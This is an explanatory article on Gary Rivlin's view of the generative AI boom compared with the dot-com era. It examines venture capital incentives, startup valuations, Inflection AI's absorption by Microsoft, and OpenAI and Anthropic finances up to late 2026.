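# Gary Rivlin on AI hype, venture capital and the risk of a bubble

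## How does Gary Rivlin compare the AI boom with the dot-com boom he covered?

Gary Rivlin is an American investigative reporter who has written about the technology industry since 1995 and covered the dot-com boom from Silicon Valley. His book *AI Valley* (HarperCollins, March 2025) follows founders and investors who tried to make money from generative AI systems such as ChatGPT. He says, roughly, that investors and promoters are behaving much as they did in the 1990s, but that the public is more afraid and the product is better.

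Rivlin covered politics before technology. According to the Observatory's profile *Gary Rivlin*, he started at the *Chicago Reader*, where he covered city politics in his twenties, and wrote two early books, one on the Chicago mayor Harold Washington and one on youth violence. His third, *The Plot to Get Bill Gates* (1999), is about Silicon Valley executives who became obsessed with beating the head of Microsoft. He then joined the *Industry Standard*, a San Francisco newsmagazine about the internet business. Its former editor, Weber (2026), recalls in *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying in Silicon Valley* that the magazine, which lasted only a few years, "both lived and chronicled" the new internet economy. Rivlin wrote an early e-book for Random House in 2001, contributed to *Wired* and covered technology for the *New York Times* from 2003 to 2005. He shared a Pulitzer Prize in 2017 for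 the Panama Papers, an investigation of offshore finance.

### The dot-com boom and its terms

The dot-com boom was a surge of investment in internet companies from about 1995 to 2000. Rivlin (2026), in *How the Rise of Generative AI Rewrote the Rules for Tech Startups*, an adapted excerpt from the book, dates its start to August 1995, when Netscape, the maker of a popular web browser, first sold shares to the public. Investors put money into hundreds of young companies that sold things online or said they would. The venture capitalist John Doerr called the boom "the greatest legal creation of wealth in the history of the planet." In 2000 share prices began to collapse, and most of the startups went out of business, but the internet kept spreading. Rivlin estimates that it took 15 or 20 years to become central to ordinary life. He remembers that it was still awkward to use in 2000, when most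 people who bought something online paid by mailing a paper check.

Three financial terms recur in his account. Venture capital is money that specialist funds raise from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy people and invest in young private companies in exchange for shares. A valuation is what the whole company would be worth at the price of its latest share sale. If a fund pays $10 million for a tenth of a startup, the startup is valued at $100 million, although nobody has paid that sum and perhaps nobody would. Rivlin often calls this "paper worth". A bubble is a period in which prices rise well above what the assets can later earn, and then fall sharply.

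Figures from Rivlin's interviews need care. In Digital Disruption's *This Is Why Big Tech Is Betting $300 Billion on AI*, a 2025 interview, he put the value on paper of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at $300 billion. The transcript of Metacast's *Episode 835*, his April 2025 conversation with the politician Newt Gingrich, mistakenly gives $300 million twice.

### How he reported the book

In late 2022 Rivlin was planning a biography of a controversial technology figure who he expected would be hostile to the project. He told the podcast of Glasp, a startup whose users share what they read, that he then opened an email Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of the professional network LinkedIn, had sent to some 2,000 people. Hoffman wrote that he was co-founding his first company since LinkedIn and that it would work on AI. Rivlin had learned the programming language Fortran at college and remembered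 how a small syntax error would stop a program, so he was struck by Hoffman's line that the machine would now learn people's language rather than the reverse. A few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, he called a venture capitalist he knew, who told him the timing was perfect.

Rivlin planned to follow three startups for his book. Inflection AI, Hoffman's new company, was building a chatbot called Pi and had a star co-founder in Mustafa Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. Andi, a search engine with a few million dollars in funding, was the underdog. Runway, which three artists founded in 2018, made software that turns written descriptions into video. After about six months, Rivlin realized that he had to give Google, Microsoft and Meta far more of the book than he had so far. He cut several chapters on Andi to a few paragraphs and gave Runway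 a couple of lines. By his count, he interviewed 150 people.

Hoffman stayed and became the main character. At a San Francisco event in April 2025, reported in Sandbox Labs AI's *AI Valley*, Rivlin explained that he likes to tell a story through people and that Hoffman was involved in most of this one. Hoffman was among the original investors in OpenAI in 2015, sat on Microsoft's board and co-founded Inflection in 2022. In another excerpt from the book, published on the website Big Think, Rivlin (2025) writes that Hoffman put more money into OpenAI in 2018, after Elon Musk walked away from it. A 2026 episode of Hoffman's podcast, Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, covers his departure from the Microsoft board and lists him as founder of Manas AI, a drug discovery company.

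Hoffman, the book's central figure, had a financial stake in the events it describes. He also gave Rivlin access to Inflection, OpenAI and other companies, according to the description in New Books Network's *Gary Rivlin, "AI Valley"*. The reviews Rivlin quotes on his own page for *AI Valley* don't mention this. A Korean reviewer in *Maekyung* called the book a masterpiece and an Indian one called it a page-turning thriller, but authors choose such quotes to sell books. A reader's comment on Bookrastinating's *AI Valley*, a page on a site for book lovers, does raise the problem, dismissing the second half as "access journalism" that treats some of its subjects too gently. One reader's comment carries little weight as criticism, but a reporter who depends on one investor for access will tend to see the boom from that investor's point of view.

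Some of Hoffman's outlook did rub off. Rivlin calls himself a "bloomer", Hoffman's word for an optimist who also wants safeguards, and he has taken up Hoffman's phrase "amplified intelligence" for what AI offers its users. On the other hand, his main finding did Hoffman's startup no favors. He concluded that the established giants would probably win, and Inflection, most of whose staff left for Microsoft in 2024, is his chief example. (Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board at the time, so the finding did not run against all of his interests.)

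### Where he sees the same boom again

Rivlin's editor pushed him to include his own history in the book and to say what had changed in 30 years. The similarity he mentions most often is easy money. In *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond*, a summary of the book, he writes that AI reminds him of the dot-com boom because investors are backing companies whose plans for a product, and for earning anything from it, are extremely vague. He likened 2023 to 1997 and 1998, when, he told Glasp, someone could write up an idea in a memo and have a company valued at $100 million a week later. In 2025 he also saw OpenAI and Anthropic in the same position as the dot-coms, which could attract users but did not know how to earn more from them than they cost.

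Rivlin also compares the promises made in each boom. In the 1990s, people said the internet would connect the world, bring peace and understanding, and make children smarter. For AI, he lists claims that it will help solve climate change, that AI tutors and doctors may narrow global inequality, and that boredom will soon be humanity's chief remaining problem. In interviews he shortens the comparison to the promises that the internet would bring world peace and that AI will cure cancer. He thinks AI may help scientists who work on cancer but does not expect it to cure the disease soon. He also thinks inflated claims do harm by feeding the skepticism of people who already doubt the technology.

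Rivlin is not entirely consistent about which claims for AI are overstated. In the radio interview behind Michigan Public's *'AI Valley' author worries there's 'so much power in the hands of few people'* (2025), he said that AI's benefits were "being overstated" and rejected the idea that it would close the divide between rich and poor countries. In the same answer, he saw much merit in the prediction that AI will steeply reduce death rates for most cancers. In the Digital Disruption interview, he first listed equality between rich and poor countries among the over-promises, then 20 minutes later called AI a potential "great equalizer". He cited a study in Nigeria in which, as he told it, students who worked with AI tutors for six weeks advanced by about two years, which is as large a claim as many he objects to.

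Rivlin seems to object mostly to the promoters' timetable. On one of his first assignments as a technology reporter, he heard from the forecaster Paul Saffo a maxim he still repeats, that people overestimate what a new technology will do in the short term and underestimate what it will do in the long term. He told the San Francisco audience that all the claims made for the internet in the late 1990s had come true, and that the mistake was to expect to get rich overnight. This is too broad if taken literally, since the claims included world peace, but it is much easier to defend as a judgment about commerce and daily habits. It also explains how he can call AI both overhyped and underhyped.

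Rivlin also recalls that established businesses in both periods feared losing what they had. In the 1990s he met booksellers and media companies that hoped the web would fade away.

### Where he sees a difference

Rivlin sees the sharpest contrast in how the public received the two technologies. By his account, critics of the early internet complained at worst about attention spans, instant gratification and consumerism, whereas AI was met with fear. He cites a Pew Research Center poll in which, as he recalls it, a majority of Americans were fearful of AI and fewer than a third were excited about it. He blames this partly on Hollywood and partly on the press. He also thinks the timing was poor, since ChatGPT appeared when distrust of the large technology companies was near its height. Unlike Netscape, an AI startup therefore has to persuade people that its product is a good thing while also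 building a company, and, as he pointed out in San Francisco, it will eventually need those same people to pay.

The polling supports his view of the present. For the 1990s he offers only his memory, and his own story of booksellers who wished the web would go away shows that not everyone welcomed it. But those booksellers feared for their trade, while the fears he describes about AI extend to machines escaping human control.

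The other large difference Rivlin sees is that the product already worked. As a reporter, he was used to companies announcing something amazing and then showing him a product that might be amazing in two years. He had been a skeptic during the dot-com years, and he told Gingrich on Metacast that he came to ChatGPT "ready to be a skeptic" again. He first asked it for a 5,000-word proposal for a book about AI, which would take him a week to write. ChatGPT produced one in about one minute or about five, depending on the interview. The writing was flat, but the draft was full of facts and ideas he could use, and he has called the experience magic ever since.

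By the time Rivlin was writing the book, he used chatbots daily, sometimes 20 times a day, to rework a sentence or catch typos. After one gave him an answer that wrongly credited him with an Emmy, he preferred tools that gave sources he could check.

This is good evidence that a professional writer found chatbots useful from the start, but little evidence on whether the companies that make them can earn a profit. The contrast with the 1990s is also weaker than it first looks, because Rivlin was skeptical of companies then and enthusiastic about a technology in 2022. In the Digital Disruption interview he recalled that in the 1990s he used email and loved browsing the web, but found the dot-com companies and some of their claims preposterous. Some of the products were good, too. Nearly every computer in the *Industry Standard* newsroom ran the search engine AltaVista one week and Google the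 next, because Google was so much better. He held both attitudes in 2025, when he used chatbots every day but doubted that most of the startups selling them would survive on their own.

Two smaller differences come up in the interviews. ChatGPT reached its first 100 million users faster than Google or Facebook did. Rivlin also says AI differs from the internet in that the people who build the models cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular answer.

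### His complaint about the press

Rivlin thinks the press was too friendly to technology in the 1990s and 2000s and has since swung too far the other way. He told the San Francisco audience that the media had done "a really lousy job" of covering generative AI. He joked that there might have been two or three days of stories about how amazing ChatGPT was before negative ones took over, about how it would ruin the college essay and schoolchildren would use it to cheat. He grants that cheating is a problem, but he rarely sees stories about uses like that of his eighth-grade son, who writes a composition and then asks ChatGPT how to improve it.

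Rivlin would like reporters to remain critical of AI but to spend less time on robots that enslave humanity and more on AI in warfare and surveillance, on scams, and on the chance that a system able to design a vaccine could also help someone design a deadly pathogen. He offers no count of articles to support his charge against the press, so it remains an impression, though he is an experienced reader who once worked for one of the newspapers he criticizes. The charge is also in tension with his own reporting. He told Gingrich that the big technology companies had proved untrustworthy and put profit ahead of safety, which gives newspapers fair reason to be suspicious of what those companies sell.

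## Why, in his account, do investors pay billions for AI companies without products?

Rivlin says venture capitalists pay billions for AI companies without products because they fear missing a great company more than they fear paying for a bad one. In talks about the book, he says that most people regret the investments that lost them money, while venture capitalists regret the ones they turned down. He thinks this makes it sensible for each investor to pay a very high price for an unproven AI company, and he says much the same of the tech giants. His argument explains why investors keep funding these companies, but it offers little guidance on how high a price is too high, which a fund's profit depends on.

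### One winner has to pay for the failures

A fund that buys shares in a startup can lose only what it put in, but there is no limit to what it can gain. Rivlin told Gingrich on Metacast that venture capitalists know most of their startups will fail, but hope that one or two in each fund will someday be worth billions or tens of billions of dollars. Turning down the next Facebook can cost a fund more than all its failures combined.

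Rivlin uses Hoffman as his example of both outcomes. Hoffman was one of the first three investors in Facebook and put in $37,500. By Rivlin's account, the shares were worth $400 million when the company went public, more than 10,000 times what Hoffman paid. Fortune (2015) put Facebook's value at $5 million when he invested, so his money would have bought about 0.75% of it. His first deal as a professional venture capitalist was Airbnb, the home rental company. People made fun of the idea that anyone would let strangers sleep on their couch, but the investment returned $1,000 for every dollar his firm put in.

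Yet Hoffman also talks about his missed chances at Twitter and YouTube, and his firm, Greylock Partners, passed on Instagram's first investment round. Rivlin values the Instagram mistake at $2 billion to $3 billion. That looks too high, since Facebook paid about $1 billion for all of Instagram in 2012, unless he is counting the later rise in the Facebook shares that made up most of the payment.

Investors describe the same fear themselves. In Fortune (2023), a partner at the venture firm Lightspeed said that fear of missing out was helping to push up AI prices, and that an investor who waits for more proof may have to pay even more later. A partner at another firm, Index Ventures, called some of the deals "kind of crazy" but thought the excitement justified overall. A speaker on The a16z Show, the podcast of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, apparently its co-founder Marc Andreessen,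 said that every time they had passed on a promising company because of its price, it had been a mistake.

A hypothetical example, not Rivlin's, shows the trouble with that rule. Suppose a $1 billion fund invests $50 million in each of 20 companies, and 19 of them fail completely. The fund bought 10% of the other company at a $500 million valuation, and that company ends up worth $15 billion. The fund gets back $1.5 billion, a 50% profit. If competition had tripled the entry valuation to $1.5 billion, the same $50 million would have bought only 3.3% of the company. The fund would have gotten back $500 million, losing half its money even though it had invested in the winner.

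With 20 equal bets and one success, the winner has to grow 20-fold just to repay the fund. Andreessen's rule works only for the winner, where $50 million became $500 million even at the tripled price. But nobody knows beforehand which of the 20 will succeed, so an investor who follows the rule pays the high price for all of them, and the fund can lose money overall even when each purchase looks sensible.

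### How much money is chasing AI startups

Rivlin thinks competition among investors has driven prices up. In his excerpt on startups, he recounts how new firms such as Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz appeared after the dot-com crash. He told Gingrich that one venture firm had counted about 3,000 angel investors (individuals who fund startups very early) in AI and 5,000 venture capitalists looking for early AI deals. He said there were fewer than 1,000 venture capitalists altogether in the 1990s. He didn't say whether the firm was counting people or companies, so the comparison is rough.

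The growth in venture investment is easier to check. Rivlin told Gingrich that it rose from about $7 billion in 1995 to a recent peak of $300 billion to $350 billion "by 2022". On Digital Disruption, he said it rose from under $10 billion in 1995 to more than $300 billion in 2021. The second date matches industry data. According to NVCA (2026), the trade association of American venture capital firms, investors put $515.8 billion into US startups in the first nine months of 2026, roughly 44% more than in the whole of 2021, the previous record year. That implies about $358 billion for 2021, which is about 25 times the 1995 figure even after doubling the latter for inflation.

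Rivlin puts investment in AI in 2024 at about $150 billion, though the Digital Disruption transcript is garbled and a generous reading of it gives a range of $130 billion to $150 billion. His figure is consistent with totals for the years before and after. The Information, a technology news site, reported that AI startups worldwide raised $76 billion in 2022 and $75 billion in 2023 up to late November. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) puts venture deals worldwide at $512 billion in 2025, with more than half going to AI.

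| Period | All venture capital | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about $7 billion (Rivlin) | |
| 2021, US | about $358 billion | |
| 2022, worldwide | | $76 billion |
| 2023 to late November, worldwide | | $75 billion |
| 2024 | | about $150 billion (Rivlin) |
| 2025, worldwide | $512 billion | more than $256 billion |
| January to September 2026, US | $515.8 billion | about $427 billion |

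American startups raised slightly more in the first nine months of 2026 than startups worldwide raised in all of 2025, and 82.7% of the American total went to AI companies. A few very large deals account for much of the rise, so the yearly total is a poor guide to what an ordinary founder with an idea can raise. The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) shows that five companies received $195.6 billion in the first quarter. In the third quarter, total investment fell to $98.4 billion, less than half the average of the previous two quarters.

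### Safe Superintelligence

Rivlin's clearest case of a company without a product is Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, founded it with two partners in June 2024 to build an AI that would be safe and far more capable than people. In April 2025 Rivlin told Gingrich that the company was worth $32 billion on paper and had no product, only "the right names behind it".

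The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) traces the rise in the company's valuation. In September 2024, investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia put in $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. In March 2025, the press reported another $2 billion investment. The valuation reached about $30 billion that year, although the company had still released nothing, and the *Wall Street Journal* attributed this to the company's reputation.

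Investors had a precedent for buying into a team without a plan. Rivlin (2025) reports in *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at “something magical”* that Hoffman led OpenAI's first commercial funding round in 2019. Hoffman said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked him to lead it because the company had no business or product plan to show investors. OpenAI limited those backers' returns to 100 times their money, and Rivlin remarks that only a venture capitalist would consider this a cap. OpenAI's later rise shows that such a bet can pay off, but one success doesn't show how often it will. Inflection also had famous founders, and it did not last as an independent company.

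Events since the interview have supported Rivlin's description. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026, when Safe Superintelligence still had no product. The company said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Press reports put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion. Safe Superintelligence had no revenue, did not intend to sell AI products in the near future, and had 33 people listed on its LinkedIn page. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might be about to show its first product.

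Nvidia's investment shows that someone was still willing to buy, but it doesn't prove that $32 billion was a fair price. Nvidia also makes the chips the company needs, so some of its investment may return as orders, a benefit an ordinary fund doesn't have. For the fund in the example above, a winner bought at $32 billion would have to reach $640 billion just to cover the 19 failures. In practice it would have to go higher, because each new sale of shares shrinks earlier investors' stakes.

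Rivlin thinks these prices are one source of exaggerated claims about AI. On Digital Disruption he said that startups that have accepted hundreds of millions or billions of dollars "have to overhype it". They must tell people that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work, is close, because a modest forecast would not justify what investors have paid.

### Why the tech giants spend too

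Rivlin estimates that a large venture firm has about $1 billion in a fund, while a leading AI company needs many times that. He says the tech giants have therefore acted as venture capitalists. Google and Amazon have each put billions into Anthropic, and Microsoft has put about $15 billion into OpenAI. Industry figures for 2026 are consistent with this. American venture funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months, about a fifth of what startups received, so much of the rest probably came from large companies and other outside investors.

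The giants spend even more on their own data centers. In late 2025 Rivlin put the combined yearly spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at $300 billion. Thompson (2026), in *‘Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question.’*, cites a JP Morgan forecast that the whole private sector will spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026. Rivlin granted that one could call the companies insane for putting in hundreds of billions and taking in single-digit billions. He still considers the spending rational, because missing AI would cost them more than wasting the money. He points out that IBM missed the personal computer and Microsoft missed the internet and then the mobile phone, which cost the companies tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in value.

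Rivlin's examples are weaker than they sound. In 1981 IBM launched the personal computer that became the standard, so it did not miss that market, but it let Microsoft and Intel take most of the profits. Microsoft did miss the phone market, yet it is still one of the giants he expects to dominate AI. It was also behind in AI until it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. It seems a rich company can sometimes start late and recover.

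Rivlin also compares two costs without asking how likely each is. In a hypothetical case, one of four companies will win an AI prize worth $2 trillion. If each has a one-in-four chance, it can sensibly spend up to $500 billion, and together they spend no more than the prize is worth. If each believes its chance is one in two, the estimates add up to 200%. Each company will then spend up to $1 trillion, and the four may spend $4 trillion in total, even though each has reasoned correctly from its own estimate.

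The investor Paul Kedrosky, whom Thompson interviewed in March 2026, calls this kind of result a "rational bubble". He compares it to the American railroads of the 19th century, where each builder expected to buy up the others after a shakeout. Builders later abandoned roughly half the track laid in the peak periods. Kedrosky hears the same reasoning from AI companies today. The giants have one better reason to spend than the railroad startups had, because they are also defending very profitable businesses, such as Google's search engine, against AI products that could replace them.

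### Whose money it is, and what it earns

In his conversation with Gingrich, Rivlin called the venture capitalists' spending rational. He also explained that most of the money isn't theirs, but he did not connect the two points. Venture firms commonly charge about 2% of a fund's size each year plus a fifth of any profit. A $1 billion fund would pay $20 million a year at that rate, whether or not its investments succeed, and a larger fund would pay more. A manager who lost money on the same deals as everyone else also has a better excuse than one who turned down the next OpenAI. Paying a very high price for a company can therefore be rational for the manager even when it is a poor choice for the pension fund that supplied the money.

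Most venture firms have earned poor returns. Rivlin says the very top firms earn 10% to 30% a year or more, while the bottom half do badly and the lower firms earn perhaps as much as the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. His estimate for the lower firms seems too high. *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑*, by the reporter 董, summarizes a September 2026 podcast in which Aram Verdiyan, whose firm Accolade Partners invests in venture funds, described a study of 3,000 American venture firms. Only 20 had tripled their investors' money after fees in three or four funds over the past two decades. The article also cites data from Cambridge Associates, an investment adviser, showing that the average venture fund of the past decade returned one to two times what investors put in. That is less than public stock markets returned, and even doubling money over ten years is a return of only about 7% a year.

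The podcast belongs to Andreessen Horowitz, and Verdiyan is one of its investors, so both have an interest in persuading people that only a few firms are worth backing. But the cash figures are consistent with that claim. Since 2022, investors in venture funds have paid in $169 billion more than they have received, according to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*. Only 18 companies went public in the third quarter of 2026, while 992 private startups valued at $1 billion or more had a combined paper value of $5.7 trillion. Some of those valuations are old. At the end of 2025, PitchBook and NVCA found that 41% of startups valued that highly had not raised money since at least 2022.

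Pension funds and endowments have responded by favoring the firms with the longest records. Firms raising their fourth or later fund took 88.2% of new venture money in the first nine months of 2026. This is a sensible response to the evidence, although a firm with a good record can still pay too much for its next deal.

Andreessen Horowitz's David George gave a reason why past returns may be a poor guide to AI. He said on the same podcast that too much money used to ruin software startups because they hired a thousand people and could not coordinate them. An AI company can spend the money on computing power, which directly improves the product, so a large investment can help create the success that justifies its price. George profits if others believe this, but the mechanism is plausible for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have products to improve and paying customers. It is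 a weaker argument for valuing Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, because its investors could not yet know whether anyone would want what it made.

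## What did the cost of AI do to the startups he followed?

Inflection AI raised about $1.5 billion and still gave up on its consumer chatbot roughly two years after its founding. It is the only one of the three startups Rivlin chose that he followed to the end, and his main conclusion depends on it. He thinks AI costs so much that the companies that dominated technology before will dominate it again. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had grown much larger than he expected, although both still depended on the tech giants for money and computing power.

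### Inflection from 2022 to 2024

Hoffman, Suleyman and the researcher Karén Simonyan founded Inflection in 2022. According to *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection* (Robison, 2024), Suleyman first wanted to build an AI "chief of staff" that would manage a person's work and private life. He kept promising it, but warned that it would take a lot of time and effort. In May 2023 the company released a more modest product, a conversational chatbot called Pi, short for "personal intelligence". Suleyman told Fortune (2023) that Pi didn't write code, school essays or marketing plans, and that these limits made it "hopefully a little bit more safe".

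Inflection hoped Pi's manner would set it apart. Rivlin (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of Inflection's Emotionally Intelligent Chatbot*, describes a "personality team" that included engineers, two linguists and a former creative director from a London advertising agency. They listed traits they wanted, such as kindness, and traits to avoid, such as arrogance. People then scored the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusted the model to give more answers like those that scored high. The team repeated this many times.

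Rivlin liked the result. His son needed brain surgery around the time Pi came out, and he tried talking to the chatbot about it. He described this on the radio program Fresh Air in March 2025; the transcript is on the page for Fresh Air's *Karen Russell's 'The Antidote' is an American epic* (2025), a book review from the same episode. Pi asked the kind of questions a friend would ask, though too many of them, and it caught his jokes. Its sympathy meant nothing to him, but he could see what it might offer a lonely person. (The operation went well.)

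Millions of people used Pi every week. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion, on top of a first round of $225 million. Its backers included Bill Gates and the actor Ashton Kutcher. But by early 2024, Rivlin writes, the founders had worked out that they needed another $2 billion for the next 12 months, more than they had raised since the company began. After that they might need $4 billion or $6 billion.

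On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan. It also hired most of Inflection's 70 employees, as The Information reported, and put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI products. What was left of Inflection turned to building custom chatbots for businesses.

Microsoft hired Inflection's staff and paid for a license to its technology but bought no shares, though Rivlin sometimes says that Inflection sold itself to Microsoft. Robison thought regulators would certainly have challenged an ordinary takeover, because the Federal Trade Commission was already examining Microsoft's $13 billion partnership with OpenAI. Britain's competition authority later decided that the deal amounted to a merger anyway, according to *Inflection AI*, a copy of the company's Wikipedia article. The authority let it stand because Inflection had a small share of the British consumer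 market.

### What the investors got back

In the Digital Disruption interview, Rivlin said Microsoft paid Inflection's investors $650 million "to make everyone happy". The total is about right, but Microsoft paid the company, and only part of the money was for investors. Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* reports that Microsoft paid $620 million for the right to sell access to Inflection's model through its own cloud service, and $33 million for Inflection to waive any legal claims over the hiring. A person with knowledge of the deal put its full cost above $1 billion, including the pay packages for Suleyman and his colleagues.

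Inflection promised first-round investors $1.50 for every dollar they had put in, and second-round investors $1.10. Hu and Varghese report in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that Hoffman's own firm, Greylock, was among the investors that received 1.5 times their money.

These promises add up to more than Inflection planned to pay. At those rates, repaying the first round would cost about $338 million and the second about $1.43 billion. According to an internal document seen by Fast Company, Inflection expected to pay out $380 million, enough for the first round but very little of the second. The technology writer M.G. Siegler suggested this was likely because Microsoft had supplied much of the later money, partly as credit for its own cloud service, and perhaps Nvidia had done something similar with chips. Such investors would not need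 the same cash refund.

Hoffman called this a good outcome for all the investors, and it was good for a failed startup. A 50% gain in two years or less is at least 22% a year, which is more than most venture funds return. But Inflection was meant to be one of the rare winners that pay for a fund's failures, and a return of 1.5 times the investment is far too small for that.

### Why the money ran out

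Rivlin's figures for the cost of AI vary between interviews. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 533*, he said a company needed tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars at the start of 2023 to train, fine-tune and run its models, and billions or tens of billions by the end of 2024. On Digital Disruption, his figures were about a tenth as large. By either account, costs rose about a hundredfold in two years. The higher starting figure fits the leading models better, since Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

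Rivlin also tends to lump together training a model, which a company does once for each version, and running it, which costs money every day. The difference matters because running costs grow as more people use the model. A social network spends very little on one more user, but a chatbot company pays for computing every time someone asks a question, and most people use chatbots for free. Rivlin told Fresh Air that heavy use costs the companies far more than the $20 a month they charge subscribers. The average free user must cost less than that. If 100 million people each cost OpenAI $20 a month, the bill would be $24 billion a year, almost three times the company's total spending in 2024.

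Rivlin evidently meant on Digital Disruption that OpenAI's revenue was almost nothing in 2022 and almost $4 billion in 2024, although the garbled transcript seems to have him say that the company made almost nothing "in 2022 and 2024". In September 2024, the press reported that OpenAI expected $3.7 billion in revenue and a loss of about $5 billion that year, which meant spending about $2.35 for every dollar it took in.

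Staff are expensive too. Startups used to pay modest salaries and make up for it with shares. In his excerpt on startups, Rivlin writes that experienced AI engineers still expected shares, plus signing bonuses and salaries that could exceed $1 million a year.

Rivlin doubts that AI companies can charge prices high enough to cover their high costs. GPT-4 was the best model when it came out, then Anthropic's Claude overtook it, and then others overtook Claude. He told Fresh Air that the leading chatbots had become about equally useful and were turning into a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly on price. He called the result something like a "race of attrition", which the company with the most money to lose will win. He said Google could afford to lose money on AI for five years or more, but a startup would find that much harder.

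### "The next Google is Google"

Rivlin began the book looking for the next Google and the next Facebook, but by the end he feared that Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, would fill those roles themselves. After giving up on the startup, one of Inflection's founders told him that no consumer AI startup would make it in the next five to ten years. That founder had just left for Microsoft and had an obvious reason to think that nobody could have succeeded, but Rivlin also points to Character.AI, a popular chatbot company whose two founders had left Google in frustration. By his account, Google spent billions of dollars essentially to hire them back.

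The giants have data and existing users as well as money. On Digital Disruption, Rivlin said that OpenAI asked to buy access to Google's data and Google refused. Google can also put its chatbot, Gemini, in front of the enormous number of people who already use its search engine. He thinks this is how Gemini became one of the two or three most popular chatbots, even though Google fell "flat on their face" with nearly every AI announcement of 2023 and 2024.

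In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to disprove all this. It released a chatbot that could compete with the American ones and said it had trained the underlying model for a small fraction of the usual cost. If a good model can be trained that cheaply, having a lot of money matters much less.

Rivlin said DeepSeek was cheaper "but hardly cheap", and that it had probably built on American breakthroughs. He expected American companies to copy its methods and spend as much as before. He thought a company that learned to train a model for a tenth of the cost would build one ten times as powerful. But he admitted that DeepSeek gave startups some hope.

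Rivlin got one detail wrong when he called DeepSeek "venture funded", because its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder. If anything, this helps his case, since DeepSeek had a wealthy parent company. The widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million also covered only the final training run of one model, not the earlier research and failed experiments.

Rivlin's forecast about spending has held up well. Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race*, reports that Microsoft spent $88.2 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets in its 2025 financial year and expected to spend about $190 billion in 2026. But Rivlin's answer covers only the race to have the best model. Many customers would be happy with last year's best model at a tenth of the price, and a small company may be able to sell them that. If everyone else could do the same, though, neither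 the small company nor Google would make much money from it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Rivlin told Digital Disruption in 2025 that he wasn't sure even OpenAI could survive. He wondered whether it was inevitable that Microsoft or Google would buy OpenAI or Anthropic, since neither startup was profitable and both needed enormous sums.

No giant had bought either company by December 2026, and their sales had grown faster than he foresaw. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put their combined annualized revenue at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. (Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its recent pace of sales.) Benjamin Todd, a writer who compared old AI forecasts with results in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), found that their combined figure had passed $100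 billion by July.

The growth has since become lopsided. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached about $81 billion at the end of October, according to its regulatory filing. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected OpenAI's figure to $50 billion. (You and Bye had used just over $40 billion for August, so their total did not depend on the inflated reports.) *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still at about $50 billion at the end of November and that its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its internal projections. Together the two companies had annualized revenue of about $131 billion.

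This is strong evidence against the view that startups can't win customers from the giants. The experience of Inflection's team at Microsoft is further evidence, because they finally had a giant's money and still fell behind. Kahn reports that after Suleyman's first year, Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot, stalled at about 20 million weekly users, while ChatGPT was on its way to 900 million. The first general language model that his division tested in public ranked far down the leaderboards. In March 2026 Microsoft merged its consumer and business Copilot teams and put Suleyman in charge of developing models instead, a change the company says he helped plan. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from training large models of its own, which helps explain the lag, but Suleyman still thought it would take two or three more years to catch up.

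But OpenAI and Anthropic still face the costs that finished Inflection. Kahn still described both companies as loss-making in May 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing. That is about 11 years of revenue at the October pace. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion of it by the end of 2030, or around $108 billion a year. Rivlin had repeated a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training a model would cost $100 billion by 2027. The commitments also cover running models for customers, so they don't confirm Amodei's figure, but they show that he had the scale about right. Anthropic would still owe the money if its growth slowed sharply, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*,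 points out that the company warns in the same filing that this may happen.

Much of this spending helps the giants. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and money. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI and agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The giants will profit as shareholders and suppliers if the startups do well. They are also the obvious buyers if the startups run short of cash. Microsoft hired Inflection's staff in a similar situation.

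But the giants also need the startups. Microsoft now uses Claude in Copilot because its business customers like Claude. It also loses access to OpenAI's technology in 2032. Microsoft would not be in this position if it could easily build its own replacement. Rivlin was right that a startup can't pay for this race alone, but he underestimated how much bargaining power a better product could give it.

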